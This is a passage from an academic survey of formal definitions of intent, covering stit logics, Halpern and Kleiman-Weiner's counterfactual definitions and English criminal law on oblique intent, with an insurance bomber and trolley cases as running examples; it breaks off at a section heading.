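In the long-shot version, planting the bomb guarantees neither the payout nor the deaths, so under this definition the bomber intends little more than planting it. The definition excludes the deaths, but it also excludes the money, which is his whole reason for acting. It therefore counts too much as intended when the bomb is certain to work and too little when it is not. Even if the bomb worked 99.9% of the time, he would intend neither result, because there would still be a history on which it failed.

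The model so far treats the insurer's payment as automatic. If the insurer is an agent who can refuse the claim, then even with a perfect bomb there is a history on which the bomber destroys the aircraft and receives nothing. Planting the bomb still guarantees the deaths but no longer guarantees the money. The bomber would then intend to kill the passengers and not intend to collect the insurance, which is the reverse of how his plan is ordinarily described.

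The definition does give the right result for Ashton's robotic surgeon. The patient will probably die during the operation but may survive, so the robot does not knowingly see to the patient's death.

### Replacing guarantees with probabilities

One way to deal with the bomb that works 99.9% of the time is to require belief instead of knowledge. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add belief operators interpreted using probability measures. One could then count the bomber as intending any result that he believes his choice makes sufficiently likely. But no reasonable threshold would include a 1% chance of a payout, so this would not help with the long-shot version.

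In *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic*, Broersen (2011) gives agents subjective probabilities for what others are choosing at the same time, and defines an attempt at some effect as a choice that maximises the chance of achieving it. To apply this to an unreliable detonator, we have to treat chance as another agent, which "chooses" whether the detonator fires.

Planting the bomb gives the long-shot bomber a 1% chance of getting the money, and staying at home gives him none, so he correctly counts as attempting to get it. But planting the bomb also gives the highest available chance of killing the passengers, so he counts as attempting to kill them too. If we used attempt as the test of intent, the money would count as intended, which it did not when the outcome had to be guaranteed, but so would the passengers' deaths, which are a side-effect.

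A definition of attempt that compares every available choice can also exclude the agent's end again. Suppose the bomber could instead burn the insured aircraft in its hangar at night, when it is empty, with a 50% chance of success. Bombing the flight is then not his best way to get the money. If he bombs it anyway, perhaps because he fears the hangar's guard dogs, he counts as attempting to kill the passengers but not as attempting to collect the insurance. Such a definition works badly for agents with several concerns, because the choice they make may not be the best one for any single purpose.

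The definition again classifies the surgeon case correctly. Operating gives the patient the best chance of survival, so the robot is attempting to save the patient. It is not attempting to kill, because death would be more likely without the operation.

### Ramírez Abarca's separate intention operator

Several stit logicians have added intention as a further element. Bentzen made it one of his two main extensions of the theory in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (2010). *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (2022), which Broersen co-authored, has an intention modality alongside those for knowledge, belief and obligation.

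Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, gives a full version of such a logic. He follows Broersen in distinguishing three categories of responsibility. Causal responsibility requires only that the agent brought the outcome about, informational responsibility that it did so knowingly, and motivational responsibility that it did so both knowingly and intentionally. If POSSIBLE(p) means that p is true on at least one history through the moment, his formulas for actively bringing about p are:

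Causal: STIT(p) ∧ POSSIBLE(STIT(¬p))

Informational: KNOW(STIT(p)) ∧ POSSIBLE(KNOW(STIT(¬p)))

Motivational: KNOW(STIT(p)) ∧ INTEND(STIT(p)) ∧ POSSIBLE(KNOW(STIT(¬p)))

Ramírez Abarca adds INTEND to the last formula, and so concedes that choice and knowledge together do not determine what an agent intends. If they did, the motivational formula would add nothing to the informational one. His thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), gives the example of someone who acts consciously but against his will because another person forces him to. The drawback, as with Rao and Georgeff's primitive operator, is that a modeller must now specify what the agent intends.

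To interpret the operator, Ramírez Abarca assigns the agent a family of sets of situations that the agent considered possible before choosing. Each non-empty set represents a present intention, and the agent intends p if p is true throughout at least one such set. Any two non-empty sets must overlap, which keeps the agent's intentions consistent with one another.

In the certain version, this cannot separate the money from the deaths. The bomber considers two situations possible, planting the bomb and staying at home. If he intends the payout, one of his intentions must contain only situations where the insurer pays, so it must contain only the bombing. The passengers die in that situation, so he intends their deaths. Rao and Georgeff avoided this result with an intention world that the bomber believes impossible, but Ramírez Abarca builds intentions only from situations that the agent considers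 possible.

The axioms give the same result, because under them an agent that intends one thing also intends whatever it knows must accompany it. In the long-shot version, he can intend the payout, which is an improvement over equating intent with knowing action. But he still intends the passengers' deaths, because they die in every situation where he is paid.

Adding the hangar as an alternative makes a difference. If burning the hangar is certain to work, the insurer pays whether the bomber burns it or bombs the flight, so he could have an intention that contains both situations. If that is his only intention, he intends to get the money but not to kill, even if he then knowingly kills by choosing the bomb. But he doesn't intend to bomb the flight either. Once we add an intention that contains only the bombing, he also intends the deaths, so in this logic he can't intend the bombing without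 intending the deaths.

The long-shot bomber raises a separate problem for the responsibility formulas. They all require that he *saw to* the outcome, so he is not actively responsible for the deaths, even if his bomb works and he intended it to. Ramírez Abarca also defines passive responsibility, for outcomes that an agent could have prevented and did not. The bomber is passively responsible, since he knew that he was not ensuring the passengers' safety and could have done so by staying at home. But that category is meant for omissions, and carrying a bomb onto an aircraft is an act.

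Every formula also requires that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome. Ramírez Abarca notes that these conditions are lenient towards blameworthy agents. Even the bomber whose bomb always works could not have guaranteed that the passengers would live, because the aircraft might still have crashed in a storm if he had stayed at home. Strictly applied, the formulas therefore imply that he is not actively or passively responsible for killing them. Broersen's deliberative operator avoids this because it requires only that the deaths were not already settled.

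### Groups, obligations and learned systems

Stit logic describes joint action more easily than most of the alternatives. A group's choice consists of the histories that all its members' choices leave open. Suppose one accomplice brings the explosive on board and another brings the detonator. Neither guarantees the explosion alone, because the other might have stayed away, but together they see to it. Any larger group that contains them also sees to the explosion, even if its other members contribute nothing, such as a sleeping passenger.

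It is less clear what it means for a group to see to something knowingly. Perhaps each accomplice must know the whole plan, or perhaps it is enough that they could work it out by pooling what they know. Broersen mentions several standard notions of group knowledge and leaves open which to combine with group action.

Obligations are also easy to add. Broersen's rules for them use only the symbol V and the existing operators, so his completeness proof for the logic of knowledge and action still applies. To require that the agent knows of the obligation, he can replace STIT(V) in each rule with KNOW(STIT(V)).

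Other stit logics derive obligations from the values of histories and can distinguish what an agent ought to do in fact from what it ought to do given its information. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate this with one of Horty's puzzles, in which someone may bet on a hidden coin. She gets €10 if she guesses correctly or declines to bet, and nothing if she guesses wrongly. If the coin shows heads, betting on heads is as good as declining, so she has no objective obligation to decline. But she can't see the coin, and declining is the only choice that is sure to pay, so subjectively she ought to decline.

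To test whether the robot that carries the bag onto the aircraft acts knowingly, we would need to know its available choices, what they guarantee, and which situations it can't tell apart. We wouldn't need to know what it values or whether it has goals, because knowing action requires no utilities. One might say that a trained network can't tell two situations apart if it receives the same inputs in both.

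That would make the test easier to apply, but it would also credit the network with knowing everything its inputs imply. If the robot's data included a passenger list, the robot would count as knowing that the flight is full, even if no part of the network used the list.

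## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: outcomes the agent acted for

Knowing action doesn't distinguish the insurance money from the passengers' deaths, because it leaves out what the bomber wants. Another group of definitions is based on the agent's reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome, so the bomber intends to get the money but not to kill the passengers.

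To use this idea, we have to know what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. The definitions below assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so we can calculate its choice. The agent's intentions follow from its causal model, probabilities and utilities, plus a list of alternative actions, so nobody has to supply the intentions separately.

### Removing outcomes from an influence diagram

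Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, applied the idea to influence diagrams. These are graphs with nodes for the agent's decisions, states of the world and sources of utility, and arrows showing how they depend on each other.

Their definition has three steps. The first is to find the policy with the highest expected utility. The second is to find the best outcome the agent can foresee under that policy, by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and taking the highest result. For the long-shot bomber, success scores 0.01 × 94.5 = 0.945 and failure scores 0.99 × (-0.5) = -0.495, so his best foreseen outcome is that the bomb works, which includes both the payout and the deaths.

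The last step is to remove nodes from the diagram. An intention is a smallest set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose removal would change the best policy. In the certain version, planting the bomb is worth -5.5 without the payout, so the bomber would stay at home. It is worth 99.5 without the deaths, so he would still plant it. He therefore intends the payout but not the deaths.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds it unclear what removing a node means, and instead forbids the node to take its foreseen value. He applies this version and the 2018 definition described below to the insurance bomber, and finds that neither counts the deaths as directly intended. (He then extends both to cover foreseen side-effects.)

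Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mainly had the trolley problem in mind. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one man. If we removed the man's death from the diagram, the agent would still throw the switch, so the death is a side-effect.

In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and they survive only if the trolley hits the man and stops. The agent would have no reason to throw the switch if the trolley were going to miss the man, but would still have one if it were going to hit him without killing him. By this definition, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Earlier studies had found that people consider throwing the switch less permissible in the loop, although the same number of people live and die.

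A third layout shows why the definition covers whole policies and not just single actions. There is one person on the main track, five on a side track, and nobody on a second side track that branches off the first. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five people, which looks wrong unless the person who throws it also intends to throw the second. The best policy is to throw both switches, and her intention covers both actions.

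### Comparing the model with people's judgements

An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values, so in the model the observer starts with probabilities for different preferences, such as wanting people dead or caring more about one's own family. The observer keeps only the preferences that would have led to the action, works out the intention under each, and calculates the probability that the agent intended harm.

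To test this, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online. Each read about a man named Hank who threw the switch in the ordinary side-track layout. The tracks held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations, each with a single person on at least one track. Participants answered yes or no to three questions: was it morally permissible to throw the switch, did Hank throw it in order to kill those on the side track, and did he throw it in order not to kill those on the main track? They then moved a slider to show whether Hank probably valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

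In every combination, more participants thought Hank had acted to save people than thought he had acted to kill. They were most likely to think he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. They found the act more permissible the more lives it saved, and less permissible if it killed his brother instead of a stranger.

The full model predicted permissibility from a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the probability that Hank intended no harm and 20% on the net number of lives saved. Its predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.97. A reduced version with three free parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

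The fit is very close, but the new data provide little evidence about side-effects because all 11 combinations used the same layout, in which killing the people on the side track never helps to save the others. The experiment varied what Hank might have wanted but not whether a death was a means. For the loop, the model matches only the direction of the earlier finding.

### Intending an action

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rebuilt the theory with structural causal models and split it into three definitions. The agent assigns a probability to each *setting*, a causal model plus a value for each thing left to chance. The long-shot bomber considers two settings possible, one where the device works and one where it fails.

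Under the first definition, an agent intended action a if it did a, had at least one alternative, and expected at least as much utility from a as from any alternative.

The second condition excludes an epileptic seizure, because the person could not have done otherwise. In a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber is holding a companion on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that his grip loosens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he had no alternative at the moment he let go, so he did not do it intentionally. If someone acts with a gun to his head, the answer depends on whether we count refusing and dying as one of his options.

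The condition about expected utility rules out intent when an accident happens to give the agent what he wants. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so he did not intend to run him over.

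The same condition gives a less welcome result for agents that choose badly. Suppose the bomb works only 0.1% of the time, so the bomber would do better to stay at home, but he plants it anyway out of bravado. The definition implies that he did not intend to plant it.

### Intending to affect something

The second definition identifies which variables an agent is trying to affect. It is based on what the agent would do if it were going to get the outcome anyway, while the 2015 version was based on what the agent would do if it could not get the outcome.

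Let REF(a), the reference set, be the alternatives with which we compare action a. Let EU(a′; O as under a) be the expected utility of a′ when, in each setting, we fix the variables in O at the values they would have had under a. An agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set of variables O′ that includes O and meets two conditions:

(a) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; O′ as under a) for at least one a′ in REF(a)

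(b) no smaller set contained in O′ satisfies (a)

Condition (a) requires that, once the variables in O′ have the values that a would give them, the agent has no further reason to prefer a to every alternative.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain the larger set O′ with another murder by Louis, this time of his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, he would plant the bomb whether or not it affected Sibella, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

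Now suppose Louis gains 50 from each death. If either Rufus or Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Under a test that fixed one outcome at a time, he would therefore intend neither death. If we fix both outcomes, he has no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends to affect both. Ashton makes the same point by giving the insurance bomber two policies, either of which would be reason enough to bomb the aircraft.

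But a larger set can also include side-effects. When Louis cares only about Rufus, fixing both Rufus's and Sibella's deaths removes his reason to act, but so does fixing Rufus's death alone. Condition (b), the minimality condition, therefore excludes Sibella's death.

Condition (b) has to cover *every* smaller set, including those that leave out the variable in question. Ashton's restatement covers only the smaller sets that still contain that variable. Read literally, the restatement implies that the bomber intends the deaths. The payout and the deaths together remove his reason to act, and the only smaller set that contains the deaths is the deaths alone, which does not remove it. Ashton still reaches the same verdict as the original condition.

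### Intending a particular result

A doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing that the operation may kill him, and he dies. The doctor was trying to affect whether the patient lived, since she would not have operated otherwise, but she didn't intend him to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore need a third definition, for intending one particular value of a variable, in this case that the patient lives.

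An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if:

(a) it intends to affect O by doing a

(b) it thinks that a could result in O = o

(c) no other value of O that it thinks could result from a has a higher expected utility

Condition (c) excludes the patient's death, because the doctor prefers the other possible result. Without condition (b), the bomber could intend to receive ten times the aircraft's insured value, since no possible result is better than that.

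Under the second and third definitions, an agent can intend an outcome that never happens, because the definitions use only what the agent believes and values before it acts. A bomber whose device fails has the same intentions as one whose device works. Ashton considers this an advantage, because the law punishes failed attempts.

### The bomber's calculation

If the bomber's only alternative is to do nothing, we can apply the second definition by comparing two numbers. One is the value of planting the bomb, which is 94.5 in the certain version and 0.45 in the long-shot version. The other is the value of doing nothing while some results turn out as if he had planted it:

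| Results fixed as if he had planted the bomb | Value of doing nothing, certain version | Value of doing nothing, long-shot version | Does he intend to affect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | |
| The payout | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| The explosion | 95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| The deaths | -5 | -0.05 | No |
| The payout and the deaths | 95 | 0.95 | Only the payout, by minimality |

In the certain version, if the payout is fixed, he gets 100 for doing nothing, which beats the 94.5 he gets for planting the bomb, so he intends the payout. If the deaths are fixed, he gets -5 for doing nothing, so he would still rather plant the bomb. If the explosion is fixed, the payout and the deaths both follow without his planting the bomb. Doing nothing is then worth 95, so he also intends the explosion as his means.

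In the long-shot version, fixing the payout means that he is paid only in the setting where the bomb would have worked, which has a probability of 1%. That is worth 1, which is more than 0.45. The deaths would lower his utility by 0.05 on average, so he would still plant the bomb. Under the third definition, he then intends the particular results that the aircraft explode and that the insurer pay.

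None of the earlier definitions handles both versions this way unless someone first specifies his aims or his decision problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not depend on how confident he is, so it handles the long shot. It also doesn't attribute to him aims he is not pursuing. If the bomb works 0.1% of the time, doing nothing is better than planting it even with no results held fixed. Every non-empty set of results then fails the minimality condition, so he intends to affect nothing by planting it.

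The deaths can still count against the bomber, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. An action's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is roughly how much more likely the action made that outcome than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was burdensome for the agent. Staying at home takes no effort, so the bomber's blameworthiness for the deaths is 1, the maximum, in the certain version and 0.01 in the long-shot version. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to combine blame and intention into a judgement of moral responsibility.

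### Choosing the reference set

The obvious reference set contains every other action, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example where this choice gives the wrong result. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. He can choose between two programmes. The first supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and the second 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each costs him 1 in overheads, so the first is worth 8 to him and the second 6, while doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses the first, and it seems clear that he intends to help both schools and clinics.

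Suppose we compare his choice with both alternatives. If he were going to support 5 schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 - 1 = 9, and he would switch to it. Holding the schools fixed is therefore enough to change his choice, so by minimality he doesn't intend to help the clinics. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, the schools alone are worth 5 and the clinics alone are worth 4, both less than the 8 he gets from his choice. Together they are worth 9, which is enough for him to do nothing, so he intends to help both.

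Doing nothing is not always the best comparison either. Suppose a man can rescue either George or both Tom and Jim, but rescuing Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10, the shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at -1. He rescues George, because that is worth 9 and rescuing the other two is worth 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save George. If it includes the morally better rescue of Tom and Jim, he also counts as intending to spare his shoes, which seems right.

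The insurance bomber's intentions can change in the same way. Suppose he could instead burn the empty aircraft in its hangar. The insurer would certainly pay, but he would have to face guard dogs, which he values at -10, so the fire is worth 90 to him. He chooses to bomb the flight because that is worth 94.5.

| Reference set | What he intends to affect |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | The explosion and the payout |
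| The hangar fire | Whether he has to face the dogs |
| Both | The explosion, the payout, and whether he has to face the dogs |

If the reference set contains only the hangar fire, fixing the payout makes no difference, because he would be paid either way. If we instead fix things so that he never meets the dogs, the fire is worth 100 and he would prefer it. All three answers make some sense, because they address different questions. The money explains why he attacked the aircraft at all, and the dogs explain why he attacked it in flight.

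The bomber does not intend the deaths under any of these reference sets. But a badly chosen set can leave him with no intentions at all. Suppose he has insured two aircraft on identical terms and bombs the first. If the reference set includes bombing the second, that alternative is just as good even without holding any results fixed, so no set of results is minimal.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise that this parameter could look ad hoc. They suggest including actions that seem appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the default action, which usually costs least, and the one best for society. They accept that people may disagree about which viewpoints to include.

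### Dividing the world into variables

The verdicts also depend on which variables the model contains. In the loop version of the trolley problem, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first use separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops. His death and the trolley's stopping both depend on the collision. As in the 2015 model, the verdict is then that the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

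They then merge the collision and the death into one variable, which determines whether the trolley stops. Fixing this variable removes the reason to pull the lever, so the agent now intends the man's death. They consider this model appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

We can do the same to the bomber by replacing the separate variables "aircraft destroyed" and "passengers die" with a single variable, "aircraft destroyed and passengers die", which leads to the payout. If this were going to happen anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 - 5 = 95, which is more than 94.5. He therefore intends the destruction and the deaths together, even though his beliefs about what will happen and his payoffs are the same in both models.

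Under the test of what the agent can imagine, a bomber intends to kill the passengers unless the bomber can picture them surviving the explosion. The result in Rao and Georgeff's logic similarly depended on including a world where everyone survives, even though the bomber was certain that nobody would. It is hard to see why intent to kill should depend on the bomber's imagination, and harder to say what an artificial agent can imagine.

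Leaving a variable out of the model can also make the definition miss one of the agent's ends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Sander Beckers with the example of a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying costs her 1, and she values the grades and the job at 10 each, so studying is worth 19. She seems to intend both. But if she were going to get good grades anyway, she would also get the job, and not studying would be worth 20. Fixing the grades is therefore enough to remove her reason to study, while fixing only the job is not, so by minimality she does not intend to get a job under the definition.

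They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If she assigns the value of 10 to this sense of accomplishment, and the grades are a means to it, then the accomplishment and the job are enough only together. She then intends the accomplishment, the job and the grades.

The problem would affect a bomber who enjoys explosions. If he values the explosion and the payout at 50 each, planting the bomb is still worth 94.5. Fixing the explosion gives him everything he wants, while fixing the payout gives him only 50. The definition therefore implies he does not intend to collect the insurance, unless the modeller separates his enjoyment from the explosion that causes it.

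### Values for impossible situations

To test whether the bomber intends the payout, we assigned a utility of 100 to the outcome in which he is paid but the aircraft doesn't explode, which he believes can't happen. Ashton objects that the 2018 definition needs utilities for such situations, which may make no sense, and asks whether those utilities then contain hidden information about causes.

The verdict relies on this value, which seems easy to defend here because the bomber would obviously take the money without the explosion. But suppose the modeller gives the payout a value only when the aircraft has exploded, because the bomber never expects to be paid otherwise. Fixing the payout is then worth 0 to a bomber who does nothing, but fixing the explosion is still worth 95 because the payout follows from it. The bomber now intends the explosion but not the money, although the modeller has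 changed only a number for a situation that never arises.

A more general difficulty, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede, is that real agents don't have a complete set of probabilities and utilities. Even for an agent that did, they add, maximising expected utility may not be the right rule. They suggest trying the definitions with sets of probabilities, or with other rules, such as choosing the action whose worst result is best.

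### Hoping and intending

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think their definition fits ordinary uses of "intends" when the action is nearly certain to have its effect, and that we often say "hopes" when it is not. It would be strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5 million top prize, even if that is why he bought it. A doctor whose operation has a 30% chance of curing a patient hopes to cure him. By this usage, the long-shot bomber only hopes to blow up the aircraft. A court would have good reason to ignore the difference, as with Ashton's assassin who fires from too far away.

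They also think that an agent can hope for any reasonably good outcome, not just the best. The lottery player might be happy with any prize over $10,000. But condition (c) of the third definition accepts only the best possible value, which Ashton calls quite extreme. Under this condition, if the insurer might pay either 80 or 100, the bomber intends to be paid 100 but not 80, although he would have bombed the aircraft for 80. Ward and colleagues add that the best value may be one the agent had no power to bring about.

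### The cost of checking

Given an agent's probabilities and utilities, a computer can easily check whether the agent intended an action by comparing expected utilities. Checking whether the agent intended an outcome is harder, because the computer must find out whether some set of variables meets the definition's condition while every smaller set fails it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If they are right, and if the levels of the hierarchy differ as computer scientists believe, the problem is harder than those in NP.

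Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect practical cases to be easier because few outcomes usually affect an agent's utility. If no more than k variables need checking together, the work grows as a polynomial of degree k in the total number of variables. For example, 20 variables form over a million possible sets, but only 1,350 of those sets contain between one and three variables.

### Intent in games

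In the bomber's model, the insurer pays automatically. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adapts the definition to structural causal games, which are causal models with decisions and utilities for several agents. Each agent's expected utility depends on all the agents' policies. The conditions for intent are otherwise the same.

Suppose the insurer is an agent that can refuse to pay, and it pays for 90% of wrecks. In the certain version, planting the bomb is worth 90 - 0.5 - 5 = 84.5. If the bomber got the same payout without planting the bomb, doing nothing would be worth 90, so he still intends to collect the money. Under the definition of intent as knowing action, he no longer intends to collect it once the insurer can refuse.

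Hammond and colleagues give an example of two robots in a warehouse. One moves quickly, and the other responds by patrolling, which obstructs the first. They conclude that the second robot does not intend the obstruction, because it is trying to affect only its own utility. This is a weak test, since fixing an agent's own utility always makes the alternatives just as good. To learn what the robot is trying to achieve by patrolling, we would need variables for the results that give it that utility.

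The adaptation also changes whose view the model represents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model represents the agent's own view. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the structure of the game, which they think may suit an arbiter or system designer judging the agents from outside. Unless we relax that assumption, we can't represent an accomplice who carries the bag on board without knowing that it could explode.

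Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest several extensions, including intentions of coalitions and intentions behind whole policies instead of single decisions. They also propose letting other agents change their policies in response, since the test currently changes one agent's decision and holds everyone else's policy fixed. For example, if an insurer knew in advance that its customer would bomb his own aircraft, it would refuse to cover him, and he would have no payout to aim for.

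## Criminal law and Ashton: foreseen side-effects as intended

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the insurance bomber did not intend to kill the passengers, because he would have planted the bomb just as readily if they were going to live. This gives him a defence to a charge of murder, even though he knew they would die. English courts, however, allow a jury to find that he intended the deaths because he foresaw them, and Ashton has turned this approach into definitions for algorithms. Lawyers disagree about how certain the deaths must be, and even about whether "intention" is the right word for the bomber's attitude to them.

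### What English judges tell juries

English judges usually leave the meaning of "intention" to the jury's good sense. In a 1976 judgment that Ashton quotes, Lord Justice James described direct intent as a decision to bring about a result as far as one can, "no matter whether the accused desired that consequence of his act or not". The result need not be likely. Oxford University Press's guidance for a criminal law textbook gives the example of Peter, who carries out a plan to kill Olive that he expects to fail. If she dies, he intended to kill her, because that was his purpose. Likewise, the long-shot bomber directly intends to collect the insurance.

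A stricter rule applies to results that are not the defendant's purpose. The leading case is *R v Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. In English law, an intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder, so the jury had to decide whether he had intended such an injury. The judge told them they could find that intention if the man had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such an injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Law Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because the judge's phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

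They approved a narrower direction. Where the defendant may not have wanted the result, the jury may not find the necessary intention unless it is sure of two things:

1. It was a "virtual certainty", barring some unforeseen intervention, that the defendant's act would cause death or serious injury.
2. The defendant appreciated this.

The Lords had changed their minds several times before this. In 1961 they accepted foresight of a "likely" result as enough, and assumed that the defendant foresaw whatever a reasonable person would have. Parliament reversed that decision in 1967. In 1975 the Lords upheld the conviction of a woman who had killed her rival's children by burning down their house, but the three judges in the majority applied three different tests of probability. The phrase "virtual certainty" comes from a 1986 decision of the Court of Appeal. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment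 in *Woollin*, accepted that under this test a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may escape a murder conviction, because he did not foresee that death as virtually certain, though he could still get a life sentence for manslaughter.

Under the direction, a jury may not find intention unless both conditions hold, but the direction does not clearly require the jury to find intention when they do. Lord Steyn wrote that, under the direction, a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. In 2003, however, the Court of Appeal held in *Matthews and Alleyne* that *Woollin* had not laid down a substantive rule of law. According to a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of criminal solicitors in London, the court decided that the trial judge had gone too far by treating appreciation of a virtual certainty as proof of intent.

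In the version of our example where the deaths are certain, then, a jury is entitled to find that the bomber intended them, but it doesn't have to. A programmer can't turn this into a complete test, because the last step is the jury's judgement.

### Certain to happen, or certain if he succeeds

The long-shot bomber's bomb has only a 1% chance of exploding, so the deaths are not a virtual certainty. Under the *Woollin* direction, the jury is therefore not entitled to find that he intended them, even if the bomb goes off. He does intend the payout, although it is equally unlikely.

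The Law Commission's *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005) reviews several attempts to close this gap. Under a draft criminal code of 1989, a person intended a result if he acted in order to bring it about or was aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In his 1990 note, J C Smith objected that being "aware" of a result sounded too much like recklessness, that the definition did not cover a bomber with an unreliable bomb, and that it could count someone as intending a result he was trying to prevent.

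The last objection draws on an example from Lord Goff. A father is trapped in the attic of a burning house with two small daughters who are too frightened to jump. He throws one of them to the crowd below and jumps with the other in his arms. The girl he threw dies. If he knew that the fall was virtually certain to kill her, the 1989 wording implies that he intended her death, although he threw her to save her life.

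The Law Commission's *Legislating the criminal code* (1993) proposed new wording in a draft bill on non-fatal offences. Under this wording, a person also intends a result if he knows that it "would occur in the ordinary course of events" were he "to succeed in his purpose of causing some other result". The bomber intends the passengers' deaths, however unreliable his bomb is, because they will be dead if he succeeds in getting his money. The father does not intend his daughter's death, since succeeding in saving her means she will be alive.

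Smith later noticed that this wording fails on the facts of *Woollin*. A man who throws a baby in a rage is not trying to cause some other result, so there is no success to imagine. He would not intend the injury even if he knew it was virtually certain. In 2005 the Law Commission therefore proposed listing the possibilities separately. On this proposal, people intend a result if they act:

- in order to bring it about;
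- knowing that it is virtually certain to happen; or
- knowing that it would be virtually certain to happen if they achieved something else they were aiming at.

A proviso adds that nobody intends a result that it was their "specific purpose to avoid".

The table applies the four wordings to the bomber, the father, and a man who throws a baby in a rage. It assumes that the father knows the fall is virtually certain to kill his daughter, and that the man knows he is virtually certain to injure the baby seriously.

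| | Certain bomb | Long-shot bomb | Father in the fire | Man in a rage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Woollin* direction | Jury may find intent | No intent | Jury may find intent | Jury may find intent |
| 1989 draft | Intent | No intent | Intent | Intent |
| 1993 draft | Intent | Intent | No intent | No intent |
| 2005 proposal | Intent | Intent | No intent | Intent |

Only the 2005 proposal gives the Law Commission's preferred answer in every column. The same paper also contained a second model, which would have put the *Woollin* direction into statute. Ashton reports that in 2015 the Commission decided that its reform of offences against the person needed no definition of intent.

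The question may soon matter more because the Law Commission (2026) has provisionally proposed an offence of first-degree murder for people who kill "with the intention to kill", which would exclude those who intend only serious harm. The Commission consulted on homicide offences from 17 June to 30 September 2026 as part of its *Law of homicide* (2026) project. If Parliament adopted the proposal, the bomber's guilt of first-degree murder would depend on whether foreseeing deaths amounts to intending to kill.

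### Purpose and knowledge in other legal systems

The American Model Penal Code avoids the problem by using two words. As Ashton quotes it, a person acts *purposely* towards a result if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. Under the Code, the bomber in the certain version purposely collects the insurance, but he kills the passengers knowingly rather than purposely.

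If an English lawyer says that the bomber obliquely intended the deaths and an American lawyer says that he caused them knowingly but not purposely, they may still agree on every fact about his state of mind. Ashton treats oblique intent as roughly equivalent to the Code's knowledge. But in his second paper, on the counterfactual definitions, he mistakenly gives the Code's wording for knowledge as its definition of acting purposely, which hides the Code's distinction between the two.

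Under the Code, knowledge also depends on what the person is aware his conduct will cause, not on what would happen if his plan succeeded. The long-shot bomber is aware that his conduct will almost certainly kill nobody, so he does not kill knowingly. At most he is reckless, meaning he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Whether a 1% risk is substantial depends on what is at stake. Ashton notes that a half-percent chance of killing someone is not comparable to a half-percent chance of breaking a window.

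German law, by contrast, recognises three degrees of intent, which the Law Commission illustrates with examples from a German textbook. The highest covers results that a person aims at. The next covers results he knows will follow, as when a man burns down his farm for the insurance, knowing that his paralysed grandmother is upstairs and regretting it because he is fond of her. The lowest covers results he foresees as possible and accepts. Two robbers who strangle their victim with a belt to subdue him, realising that he might die, have this kind of intent. The long-shot bomber may also have it, if he accepts that his bomb might kill people.

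Anyone who bases a formal definition of intent on the law therefore has to choose a legal system, and sometimes an offence within it. Lord Steyn warned in *Woollin* that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law.

### Ashton's requirements

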